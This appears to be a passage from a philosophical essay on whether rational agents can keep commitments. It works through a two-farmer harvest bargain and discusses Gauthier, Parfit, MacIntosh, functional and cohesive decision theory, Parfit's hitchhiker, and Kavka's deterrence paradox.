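If resolute choice works by giving people new preferences, it is a version of the strong claim, not an alternative to it. A resolute farmer who goes to the field does prefer going if "prefer" simply means "choose", but that settles the question by definition.

Piper's account can be read either way on whether acting resolutely changes the agent's preferences. Piper writes in one passage that the agent's planning yields a rule that guides later choices and "shapes the agent's preferences accordingly". In another, Piper equates acting resolutely with acting on one's genuine preferences and keeping them consistent, which suggests that the agent had them all along.

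Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate preferences about actions from preferences about outcomes. A resolute farmer prefers to help because his plan includes helping. He can still think that getting help without returning it would be a better outcome than mutual help, and he would be delighted if his neighbour released him from his promise. By this standard his utility function, which ranks outcomes, has not changed.

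We can distinguish Gauthier's farmer from one with a breach penalty of 5 by varying the numbers. If helping his neighbour costs c instead of 2, Gauthier's farmer keeps his word as long as 5 − c is at least 0, so he accepts any cost up to 5. The farmer with the penalty does the same, apart from ties. The two differ if helping costs the usual 2 but someone offers an extra 4 to stay at home. With the penalty, staying at home is worth 5 − 5 + 4 = 4, which is more than the 3 from helping, so that farmer takes the bribe. Gauthier's farmer keeps his word, because he compares 3 with the 0 he would have had without a deal, and the bribe changes neither number.

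A farmer who has changed how he decides might still break his word for an enormous bribe. Gauthier allows that people can reasonably change their minds when their situation differs significantly from what they expected, but he doesn't work out how different it has to be. For ordinary bribes, though, this farmer is more reliable than one who has taken on a moderate penalty.

### Rational to become, irrational to do

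Parfit agrees that the farmer should make himself trustworthy if he can, but denies that this makes it rational to help in the second week. In his view, it can be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to give it to ourselves, even though the acts it leads to are irrational. His reply, finished in 1994, addresses Gauthier's earlier work.

Parfit's first case is adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber says that he will start killing your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, so that he can see that threatening you is pointless. Taking the drug is rational. But while drugged, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them, and beat your children because you love them. Gauthier replied that these acts are good for you, since they convince the robber that you are immune to threats. Parfit then changes the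 case so that the robber watches you take the drug and knows what it does. Your crazy acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from a disposition that you benefited from acquiring, so Gauthier would have to call them rational.

This seems to refute the idea that an act is rational whenever it comes from a useful disposition. It is less of a problem for the 1994 theory, which is about ways of deliberating. A man who burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them isn't deliberating in any way that serves his aims. He also never formed an intention to burn them, so he has no commitment to honour.

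The second case is more troublesome. You and I are alone on a desert island, and you have a bomb. You keep threatening to blow us both up unless I work for you, so I turn myself into someone who ignores threats, and you can see that I have. One day you forget that I've changed, and threaten to set off the bomb unless I give you a coconut. If I refuse, we both die. Gauthier once accepted that refusing would be rational, but later said that people needn't stick to a disposition that they know has made their lives go worse.

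Parfit answers by supposing that I would have died long ago if I hadn't learned to ignore threats. The disposition has then done me more good than harm over my whole life, even if it kills me today. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so I would lose almost nothing by giving up the coconut, and refusing would be absurd. Yet even if refusing kills me, I will be no worse off than if I had never learned to ignore threats, so by Gauthier's test for policies, it seems I should stand firm.

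The natural repair is that we should act on a disposition only while having it is still in our interests. Parfit thinks this would save my life on the island but ruin the defence of promising. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is making his bargain, but by the time he has to keep it, he would be better off without the trait, unless he is negotiating another bargain then.

If Parfit is right, the late farmer has no reason to complain. She needs to know that the early farmer will come, and it doesn't matter to her whether coming is rational. But whether he believes it is rational may affect whether he can become trustworthy. Parfit admits that it may be hard, without drugs or hypnosis, to acquire a disposition to do something you believe is irrational. It might be easier if you came to believe that keeping your word is rational, though nobody can easily adopt a belief just because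 it would be useful.

Even if the belief were useful, that wouldn't make it true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and conceded that it could then be rational to hold false ones. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally. Parfit also reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's early argument. Gauthier started from the ordinary view that we should do what is best for ourselves, and concluded that by this standard we should adopt a different view. Kagan objected that if the ordinary view is true, its replacement is false, and if the ordinary view is false, it gives us no reason to accept the replacement.

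### What should we judge a method by?

Gauthier discusses an opponent who argues much as Parfit does, and traces their disagreement to the opponent's comparison of actions with beliefs. A belief can be useful but false because its truth doesn't depend on how we reason. The opponent assumes that the right action is also independent of how we reason, and is whatever will make things go best from now on. On this view, a method of deliberating is correct if it aims at that, however badly it turns out for the person who uses it.

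Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard for single actions. The farmer wants his life to go well, so he should judge a method of deliberating by all the results of using it, including both the actions it selects and the actions it makes possible. Deliberating in Gauthier's way lets the farmer give a sincere assurance and get his neighbour's help, which he can't do if he always chooses what is best from that moment on. Gauthier's method is therefore the rational one, and so are the actions it selects, including a day's work in her field.

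This avoids Kagan's objection, because Gauthier no longer starts from the view he wants to replace. He grants that his opponent's position is consistent but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and he thinks it is a mistake to accept that result when another account is available.

Parfit doesn't think self-defeat is a defect. He argues that circumstances can reward any kind of irrationality, including bad reasoning about matters of fact, and that we wouldn't redefine good reasoning as whatever kind is rewarded. That is a fair point, but in comparing action with reasoning about facts, Parfit assumes what Gauthier denies, that whether an action is correct doesn't depend on how well the agent's life goes when he deliberates in a given way.

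The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks the dispute partly reflects two ways of building a theory of rationality. One starts from ends that rational conduct should bring about. The other starts from an ideal of the rational person and counts conduct as rational if it fits that person's principles or motives. If Darwall is right, examples alone are unlikely to settle the dispute.

Some philosophers still defend judging a method of deciding as a whole. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, considers when it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating that sometimes has us act against our preferences. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses an agent whose preferences run in a circle. She would swap A for B, B for C, and C for A minus a small amount of money. If she makes every swap she prefers, she ends up with A again and less money. To avoid this, she has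 to refuse a swap she would like to make. Thoma doesn't find this very puzzling if rationality can apply to a whole series of choices, which many decision theorists deny. The example weakens the assumption that acting against a present preference is always irrational. It doesn't show that the farmer should help, because his preferences don't run in a circle.

### Once the corn is in

The objections so far concern whether Gauthier has the right standard for rational action. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, argues that even if he has, it won't get the farmer to the field. MacIntosh was writing about nuclear deterrence, for which the philosopher Mark Vorobej had made a similar argument, but he applies the point to cooperation too. In the harvest case it runs as follows:

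1. A disposition is rational if having it best serves the agent's aims, and an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.
2. In the first week, a disposition to return help serves the early farmer best, because it gets him 3 instead of 0.
3. Once his neighbour has brought in his corn, a disposition to stay at home serves him best, because it gets him 5 instead of 3.
4. So in the second week he should replace the first disposition with the second, and act on that.
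5. She can foresee this, so she doesn't help him.

This is the *reversion problem*. The farmer adopted a new way of deciding for the sake of aims he still has. As soon as it has served those aims, they give him reason to abandon it, and he ends up doing just what a straightforward maximiser would do.

MacIntosh thinks the 1994 theory has the same problem. The problem isn't obvious, because under that theory's test the farmer compares keeping his word with never having given it, and the result is the same however often he makes the comparison. But he adopted the test because deciding that way would serve his aims, and once his neighbour has finished, dropping it would serve them better. Consulting the test about whether to drop it can't help him unless he already has a reason to keep using it.

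In the earlier article MacIntosh considers several defences Gauthier might offer. One is that it is rational to act on a plan made while the choice still lay ahead. But the farmer's choice still lies ahead on the morning after the neighbour finishes, and he could make a different plan then. Another is that the farmer should now judge his options by the disposition he chose rather than by his preferences. But the only argument for choosing that disposition was that it served his preferences, and it no longer does. A third is that the disposition must make helping rational, since otherwise it would be useless for getting help, but this shows only that such a disposition would be worth having if it existed.

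The early farmer could avoid the problem by making his disposition impossible to remove. MacIntosh compares this to a doomsday machine inside a person's head that goes off whatever the person then wants. It would reassure the late farmer as well as any other doomsday machine would. But the early farmer would go to her field wishing he could stop himself, and by Gauthier's own standard he ought to stop himself if he could. Parfit makes a related point that if the man on the island can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, we may blame him less, but his refusal is no more rational.

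Gauthier's reply appears in a footnote of MacIntosh's. He suggested in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would revert never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know its commitments were empty. The farmer in the numbered argument gets 0, so whatever he adopted in the first week wasn't the method that would have got him 3.

MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that a new way of choosing can fit the description if it still serves the same aims. He would change the aims instead, so that the agent has no reason left to stay at home in the second week.

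His argument is convincing only if the farmer reopens the question of how to decide and settles it by looking at what will serve him from then on. A man who had always deliberated in Gauthier's way wouldn't settle it like that. He would see that staying at home was worth 5 but consider this irrelevant, since he had given his word and was better off for having done so. But then he wouldn't have modified himself by promising. The harder case is a straightforward maximiser that wants to become like him. It adopts the new method in the first week because of what the method will bring from then on. Unless the change also removes its habit of choosing methods for that reason, the habit will lead it to drop the method a week later.

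## Do decision theories that choose whole policies make self-modification unnecessary?

A straightforward maximiser that adopts Gauthier's method for the sake of a bargain seems to have reason to drop it as soon as it has received the benefit of the bargain. Some decision theorists think the agent started with the wrong decision rule. They argue that an agent with a better rule could keep its word without changing itself, because keeping its word would already be its best choice when the time came.

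### A driver who reads faces

Their usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she is very good at spotting lies. In the version quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, both are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions. The hitchhiker says he will pay, but Ekman tells him he is lying and drives off.

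This is the harvest problem with higher stakes. The ride corresponds to the late farmer's help, and the payment corresponds to the day's work in her field.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. In town, paying can no longer affect whether the hitchhiker gets his ride, so he keeps the money, as a straightforward maximiser would. Under its main rival, *evidential decision theory*, he chooses the action he would be happiest to learn he had taken. He would also keep the money in this case, since he already knows he is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that followers of either theory would do better if they could bind themselves to pay before the driver decided.

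### Choosing what a procedure will output

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*. Someone who follows it treats his decision as the output of a procedure, and other people may be able to predict that output. He chooses the output that would give the best result, taking into account everything that depends on it, including the predictions.

They explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work and are used to add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. In the same way, the driver can work out what the hitchhiker's procedure will output before he reaches town. So when the hitchhiker considers keeping the money, he should imagine that the driver would probably have left him in the desert, not that he would be in town $1,000 richer.

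In their version, the driver's predictions are 99% accurate, the ride costs $1,000, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000, with dollars standing for utility. If the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, the hitchhiker has these options:

| Output in town | She predicts correctly (99%) | She makes a mistake (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
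| Pay | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Keep the money | −1,000,000 | 0 | −990,000 |

He therefore pays, and he would pay even if she were right only 51% of the time. His utility function hasn't changed, and he would still rather have had the ride for free.

The early farmer can reason in the same way. Let r be the chance that his neighbour helps a man who will return the favour, and s the chance that she helps one who won't. Then "help" is worth 3r to him and "stay at home" 5s, so he should help if 3r is greater than 5s, the same condition that made a breach penalty worth adopting. If his neighbour is equally accurate about both kinds of men, she has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. The functional farmer is therefore trustworthy in exactly the cases where another farmer would want to make himself trustworthy.

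He also avoids the reversion problem, because he evaluates a change of method the way he evaluates everything else. If his procedure had him drop his commitments after the harvest, his neighbour would probably have foreseen it, so dropping them is worth only 5s. Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory is stable in this way in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on how it decides.

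*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In the version they prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy, which specifies what to do after each thing it might observe. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned how things turned out. Once in town, an updateless hitchhiker knows that the driver rescued him, but he still gives weight to the possibility that she would have left him behind.

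Functional decision theory is incomplete. It asks what would have happened if a procedure had given a different output for the same input. But the actual output is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 added up to 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general method for answering such questions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood.

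This matters little for the hitchhiker, because the story specifies how well the driver predicts him, but it matters more for the farmer. If his neighbour trusts him because he has an honest-looking face, which he would have whatever he meant to do, then r and s are equal and he should stay at home. To apply the theory, he has to know how much her opinion of him depends on the decision he is now making.

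### Values or a way of deciding?

If we saw the hitchhiker pay, we couldn't tell whether he was following this theory or simply wanted to pay. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two explanations. The first is that he values benefits to his rescuer as well as to himself, and the second is that he cares only about himself, but only people who decide in a way that leads them to pay get out of the desert. The post says that observation can't distinguish the two and favours the second because it makes fewer assumptions.

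The first commenter disagreed and suggested that natural selection gave people ordinary ways of deciding, an aversion to breaking promises, and faces that make them bad liars. On this account, the hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees that he probably means it, and the hitchhiker later pays because breaking his promise would bother him more than losing the money. This explanation again relies on the breach penalty and needs no new decision theory.

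A single payment fits all of these explanations, but they predict different behavior in other cases. Suppose one man cares enough about the driver to give her $1,000, another would lose a lot of utility by breaking his promise, and a third is selfish but follows functional decision theory.

| Situation | Cares about her | Hates breaking promises | Follows functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised, and she could predict him | Pays | Pays | Pays |
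| He promised nothing, but she could predict him | Pays | Keeps the money | Pays |
| He promised, but she would have rescued anyone | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| He never needed a ride and just meets her in town | Pays | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

In the LessWrong post's version, the hitchhiker and his rescuer never speak, so it belongs in the second row and the commenter's explanation doesn't cover it.

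If the driver is 99% accurate, the functional hitchhiker would pay up to about $990,000. If she is 60% accurate, he would pay only up to about $333,000. The most that the man who hates breaking promises will pay once he is in town depends on how much he hates breaking them, not on the driver's accuracy.

Most people who make promises seem closer to him. They think that they should keep a promise even to someone who would have helped them anyway, and that they owe nothing to a stranger who silently predicted they would pay. Functional decision theory explains how a selfish agent could be worth trusting, but gives promising hardly any role. At most, the hitchhiker tells the driver what he is offering by making the promise.

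People's reactions to a related puzzle support the same conclusion. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you see two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because she expected you to leave the first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is exactly equivalent to paying the driver, yet the most common view is that you should take both boxes. They suspect that people are reacting to how the stories are told, though they also mention that a hitchhiker who keeps the money betrays someone who saved his life. The second explanation seems better to me than it does to them because it makes people's reactions consistent, since nobody in the box story has received a promise or rescued anyone.

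Schwarz thinks that the right values can provide most of the benefits claimed for the new theory. He writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others. Similarly, a blackmail victim with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so he can refuse without a new decision rule.

Some bargains require a change of values. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, your mother offers to pay for your lunch if you alter yourself so that eating animals repels you, and she can tell if you are lying. Adopting a policy of not eating meat wouldn't earn you the lunch, because she is paying for the revulsion. The example shows a limit on what choosing a policy can achieve, though it isn't a fair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The late farmer doesn't require a change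 of values, because she only wants her corn brought in.

### What would a causal agent turn itself into?

A functional agent does not need to modify itself before dealing with the driver, but an agent that follows causal decision theory does. Suppose the causal agent can rewrite itself on Monday and expects to meet the driver on Tuesday. Rewriting itself will affect what she sees in its face, and so whether she rescues it. By its own theory, it should therefore become an agent that pays, which it could do by acquiring a breach penalty or changing its decision rule.

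The agent would, however, turn itself into something that pays drivers who judge it after the change and cheats those who judged it before, even if they are all equally accurate. Suppose another driver will come on Wednesday, and she has already decided whether to stop by studying a film of the agent made on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can affect her decision, so on Monday it sees no benefit in becoming an agent that would pay her. The program in the retro blackmail story left itself unchanged for the same reason.

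In an extreme example from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction before the agent is born. An agent that follows causal decision theory will then take both boxes, even if it can bind itself to any future choice, because it can't act before the prediction is made.

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize causal decision theory because, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it for future problems. Some of its defenders accept this implication, much as Parfit accepts that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally.

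### Acting as though bound

One could also defend the straightforward maximiser by saying that it reasons correctly but lacks a useful ability. Meacham discusses such a defence from 2004 by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, which uses a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10.

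Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she accepts each one and ends with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that the story shows the value of being able to bind oneself, not a flaw in her reasoning.

Meacham objects that if Eve can bind herself, she has extra options and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one, especially when other decision rules would have kept her in Eden without any binding.

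He describes one such rule, *cohesive decision theory*. The agent considers complete strategies, which specify what to do in every decision it might face. It works out the expected utility of each from its initial beliefs and utilities, then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. It doesn't need willpower or a plan made in advance. An early farmer who had never thought about bargains before this week would return his neighbour's help, because he would have bound himself to do so.

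The rule has its own problems. It depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever the agent happened to believe first. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have had with no evidence at all, but those are hard to identify. The rule also doesn't account for the chance that the agent won't follow its strategy. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar and expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. By the same reasoning, the rule could require a farmer to promise work that he expects to be too lazy to do.

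### One commitment to cover everything

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) gives self-modification a role again. Schmied suggests that functional decision theory is easier to accept as advice about how to commit yourself than as a theory of which choices are rational. Everyone agrees that, before you get lost, it would be good to bind yourself to pay the driver. So, on this view, you should make a single "great commitment" now to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to.

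Schmied's hitchhiker reaches the cash machine wishing he could keep the money. He thinks paying is irrational, but he can't imagine walking away. On this view, decision theory defines what is rational, and a separate "commitment theory" describes how to make our future selves depart from it. Schmied says the result matches functional decision theory in practice, without having to claim that we can influence the past.

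Schmied calls the benefit of the great commitment tautological. This is true only in the thin sense that it is good to be committed to whatever it is good to be committed to, and someone who makes the commitment doesn't yet know what it covers. One reader asked whether he had just bound himself always to demand $9 when dividing $10 with someone who could refuse the split. Schmied leaves such details to later research.

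It is also unclear whether the great commitment would leave a person's utility function unchanged. Schmied describes it as a psychological change, a new sense of what it is to act correctly out of loyalty to one's past self. But one of his characters, tempted to break it, thinks that he would hate himself if he did. This self-hatred sounds like a very large breach penalty, attached to every commitment he would have wanted to make.

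A commenter named Wei objected that Schmied concedes too much by agreeing that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Wei argued that we should first rule out a simpler account, on which we just do what is rational at all times. Schmied largely agreed. He prefers a different framing and presents this one as a way to persuade people who find functional decision theory absurd.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

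Critics find functional decision theory absurd in how it treats commitments that have already failed. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you, costing you $1,000,000, unless you pay her $1,000, and she makes her demand only if she predicts you will pay. Like Patrick in Pruss's example, an agent who follows the theory refuses. The agent refuses even when she has demanded payment by mistake, provided she makes such mistakes less than 0.1% of the time. Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. He thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin if you will never be in such a situation again. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

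The philosopher Will MacAskill sharpened the objection with an example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb, and taking it will burn you to death. The right-hand box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions.

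A policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death and is otherwise free, whereas a policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly costs $100. Unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion, the first policy has the higher expected utility. So a functional agent takes the left-hand box, even though it can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates the principle that you should take the better option when you know for certain what each will bring, which he thinks any plausible decision theory should respect.

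Defenders reply that he is judging the policy by the one case where it fails. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* stresses that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, so one can't hold the prediction fixed while asking what the agent should do. Agents who would take the left-hand box almost never see a bomb in it, and nearly always save $100. A commenter on Schwarz's post made a similar point about blackmail. Schwarz answered that the bad case is still possible if the predictor is fallible, and that a decision theory should give good results in any situation, however the agent got there.

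Each side is right about a different question. If we are choosing how to build an agent that will face such predictors, we should build one that takes the left-hand box. It doesn't follow that a person who sees the bomb has a good reason to take that box, and the defenders' statistics can't give her one, because she already knows that her case is an exception.

The hitchhiker's position is different, because he has had his ride by the time he pays. Even after paying, he is far better off than if he had never dealt with the driver, so paying passes Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance. Taking the bomb fails the test because it brings nothing in return. Someone who follows the test can therefore pay the driver, help with the harvest and still take the right-hand box. Following it costs $100 for the box, and $1,000 whenever a blackmailer correctly predicts that one will pay.

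## Is it rational to acquire new preferences in order to be trusted?

The early farmer still wants to spend the second week at home, whichever new way of deciding he adopts. MacIntosh's solution is for the farmer to change what he wants. In papers published between 1991 and 2013, he argues that an agent that stands to gain from other people's trust should come to prefer keeping its word, and will then keep it for the ordinary reason that it prefers to. This is the fullest philosophical defence of the idea that a commitment can rest on a new utility function. It needs no new theory of rational choice, because the farmer is a straightforward maximiser in both weeks and only his preferences differ.

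### Getting what you want by wanting something else

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, gives an example. I have many marbles, you have none, and you want as many of mine as you can get. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, since I could then relax. If you go on wanting as many as possible, you get none. Your present desire is better satisfied by five marbles than by none, so it gives you a reason to abandon it.

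People can uncontroversially acquire some new wants rationally. Someone who wants to get into graduate school will come to want good grades, and someone who loves Fellini's films will want to see one she has just heard of. In both cases the new want depends on what the thing is like or what it leads to. MacIntosh adds that you can also have reason to want something because *wanting* it would help you get what you already want.

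His argument has five steps:

1. A rational agent acts on the preferences it has when it acts.
2. Sometimes other people will serve those preferences only if they can see that the agent has different ones.
3. In such a case, acquiring the different preferences is the best way to serve the present ones.
4. So a rational agent acquires them.
5. When its turn comes, it acts on the preferences it has by then, and these favour keeping its word.

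If the early farmer keeps the preferences he has in the first week, his neighbour refuses to help and he gets 0. If he comes to prefer returning her help to staying at home, she sees this and helps him, and he ends with 3 by his first-week preferences. So he has reason, by those preferences, to replace them. In the second week he would rather spend the day in her field, so he goes. He never acts against what he wants at the time, whereas Gauthier's farmer returns the help even though he would still prefer to get hers for free. As with the breach penalty, the change benefits him only if the neighbour is good enough at telling who has made it.

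MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, turns this into a general test. A set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not serve it better. The early farmer's preferences fail this test, but most preferences pass, because people who want something usually try to get it. A man who likes chocolate, for example, will get more of it if he keeps liking it.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that the farmer can keep his new preference after his neighbour has helped him, even though he acquired it only to get her help, because the reason for acquiring a preference is distinct from its object. He acquires the preference for the sake of his harvest, but it is a preference for returning her help for its own sake. Similarly, a man may take up golf to please his boss and still love it after the boss retires.

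### How narrow is the new preference?

The farmer need not become generally helpful. His old preferences serve him well in most of life, so MacIntosh thinks he should make only "the minimum mutilation required". He still dislikes field work and doesn't care how his neighbour fares, but he makes an exception for work he had to commit himself to in order to influence someone whom his commitment could influence.

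If he learns in the second week that she would have helped anyone who asked, the exception doesn't apply and he stays at home. MacIntosh describes what happens to the new desire in two ways. It may disappear, as Hume thought a desire does when we discover that it rested on a false belief. Or he may still want to return help to people he influenced, but she isn't one of them.

This makes him less reliable than most people think a promiser should be. Stranded in the desert, he would pay a driver whose decision to rescue him had depended on his commitment, but not one who would have rescued anybody. A follower of functional decision theory does the same. He breaks his promises to people who would have helped him anyway, although the ordinary view is that he owes them what he promised too.

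The five steps also help settle how strongly he should want to keep his word. In the earlier storm example, a moderate breach penalty served his original ranking better than a very large one. By that ranking, he should acquire a moderate preference for keeping his word, as long as it is strong enough for his neighbour to help him.

Once his neighbour has brought in his corn, the farmer would rather help her than stay at home, so he has no more motive to undo the change than to cancel a breach penalty that had altered his ranking. MacIntosh thus solves the reversion problem, since the farmer would change again only if doing so served his *new* preferences. MacIntosh describes such a case in his article on nuclear deterrence, and we can adapt it to the farm. Suppose a busybody bars the farmer from his neighbour's field but offers to do the work himself if the farmer stops caring whether anyone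 does it. Since the farmer now wants the work done, he should give up that preference.

The strong claim is that promising itself changes the agent's utility function, but MacIntosh defends a change that comes before the promise and makes it possible. In a note to the same article, he suggests that an agent could rationally start to value promise-keeping first and give its word afterwards. In his 2013 paper, too, the agent's desires change just before it commits itself. So the prospect of the bargain changes the farmer's utility function, and he can then promise sincerely. If his neighbour could read his preferences from his face, the farmer would not have to promise anything.

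### Would the change happen by itself?

A pill or a hypnotist could give the farmer his new preference, but MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent wouldn't need either. He asks us to imagine people whose desires change automatically whenever the change would make what they want more likely to happen. These people always do what they want and never have to abandon a useful intention. They might pity the rest of us, who can't sincerely make the promises and threats that would improve our lives.

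He supports this with two analogies. When you see that an action would bring about something you want, you come to want to do it. When you see good evidence that it will rain, you come to believe it will. You don't decide to have the new desire or belief, and nobody asks how you managed it. MacIntosh thinks the farmer's preference would change in the same way, as a response to his situation. This view is compatible with Hume's point that nobody can create a sentiment by willing it, because the farmer doesn't will the change.

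The analogies suggest that rational people respond automatically to good reasons, but they don't show that the usefulness of a desire is a good reason for having it. Dark clouds bear on whether it will rain, and an action's results bear on whether the action is worth doing. In neither case does the new attitude arise because it is useful to have. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe on a clear day that it was raining, you would see the benefit and still believe that it was dry. MacIntosh himself says that a belief held for money would be irrational. He recognises that his claim depends on usefulness making a desire rational, and he thinks people consider a pill necessary only because they doubt that it does.

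MacIntosh makes the claim only about ideal agents. By his standard, a farmer whose desires don't respond in this way is irrational in that respect and should look for a hypnotist. If hypnosis lowers the farmer's utility by 1, he ends with 2, still better than the 0 he would get without it.

### The deterrence paradox

MacIntosh developed much of his theory for threats, using a problem from Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). In it, a nation can prevent a nuclear attack by its rival only if it really intends to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka argues that forming the intention to retaliate could be right even though carrying it out would be wrong. He also argues that a rational and good leader could not form this intention,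 since she would know she had conclusive reasons not to act on it.

MacIntosh supposes that the leader cares only about minimizing the total harm to everyone. On his figures, an attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation another 50.

| What happens | Total harm | Her ranking before she changes | Her ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | Best | Best |
| Attack without retaliation | 50 | Second | Worst |
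| Attack and retaliation | 100 | Worst | Second |

Suppose a leader hates harm. If she can't sincerely threaten to retaliate, her rival attacks and the harm is 50. If she can, the chance of an attack falls to 1%. An attack followed by retaliation would cause harm of 100, so the expected harm is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Becoming a retaliator would reduce expected harm even if it only lowered the chance of an attack to 49%. She therefore has reason to acquire a preference for retaliating, even though she hates the harm that retaliation would cause.

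Her new preference is as narrow as the farmer's. She still wants to minimise harm in everything else she does, and she would spare an attacker whose missiles were committed before her threat could influence him. But an attack doesn't prove the attacker was beyond influence, because even a threat that works 99% of the time can fail. If it fails, she retaliates willingly, which is rational under MacIntosh's theory.

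It is difficult to keep MacIntosh's account of promises and drop his account of threats, because some promises have the same structure as threats. In Gauthier's riskier harvest, the deal has a one-in-five chance of leaving you with nothing. Gauthier's test would then let you break your promise, so your neighbour won't help. Under MacIntosh's theory, you come to prefer returning the help however your own harvest turns out. Your neighbour can then rely on you and helps, so your expected payoff is 6.4, compared with 5 without a deal. But if you are unlucky, you spend a day in your neighbour's field and end up 5 worse off, by your original ranking, than if you had never promised. The leader whose threat has failed also ends up worse off by the original ranking, with far more at stake.

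Gauthier would say that an ordinary promiser is at least better off than if he had never given his word. MacIntosh calls this a consolation. The promiser still gives up something he could have had by breaking his word, and MacIntosh thinks this sacrifice differs from the retaliator's only in degree. He also points out that a leader who refuses to make threats avoids an unlikely disaster but accepts a certain one. These are good replies to someone who thinks a maximiser can keep promises without changing its preferences, but they don't make the retaliation easier to accept.

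Threats also raise a problem that the harvest doesn't. Suppose John is considering blackmailing Patrick, and both men's desires change automatically when this is useful. John would gain by coming to want to carry out his threat if Patrick refuses. Patrick would gain by coming to want to refuse whatever the consequences. MacIntosh's agents threaten only people whom their threats can influence, but whether Patrick is such a person depends on what he has come to want. The five steps don't determine whose desires change first. Neither farmer has to change before the other, because both gain from the same change in the early farmer's desires.

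### Wanting something only because it pays to want it

The million dollars in the toxin puzzle gives you an excellent reason to *want to want* to drink the toxin, but it seems to give you no reason to want to drink it, because the money doesn't make drinking it any less unpleasant or pointless. Philosophers call the money the wrong kind of reason for the desire. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, writes that facts give us reasons when they count in favour of having some belief or desire, or of acting in some way. The million counts in favour of having the desire to drink the toxin without counting in favour of drinking it.

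In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff raises a related worry about theories on which someone who intends to mow your lawn thereby comes to want this more than anything else. He thinks these theories disturb the usual connection between preferring something and judging it preferable. The early farmer would disturb it too if he preferred a day in the field while still judging a day at home better.

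MacIntosh considers the objection that showing a preference to be useful should lead us only to want to have it. He replies that in cases like these, showing that a preference is worth having also shows that its object is worth preferring. The critic denies exactly this, so MacIntosh's second reply is stronger. If the critic is right, the agent should acquire the preference through conditioning and take the cost of the treatment into account. The farmer can then no longer change his preferences automatically, but it can still be rational for him to change them.

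Kavka put a different version of the worry to MacIntosh in a referee's report. If each preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, why should it matter to us whether any of them is satisfied? MacIntosh answers that the chain starts with preferences that we are born with and never had to justify. If we want something for its own sake, it already matters to us. Such a preference is reasonable unless we could satisfy it better by having a different one.

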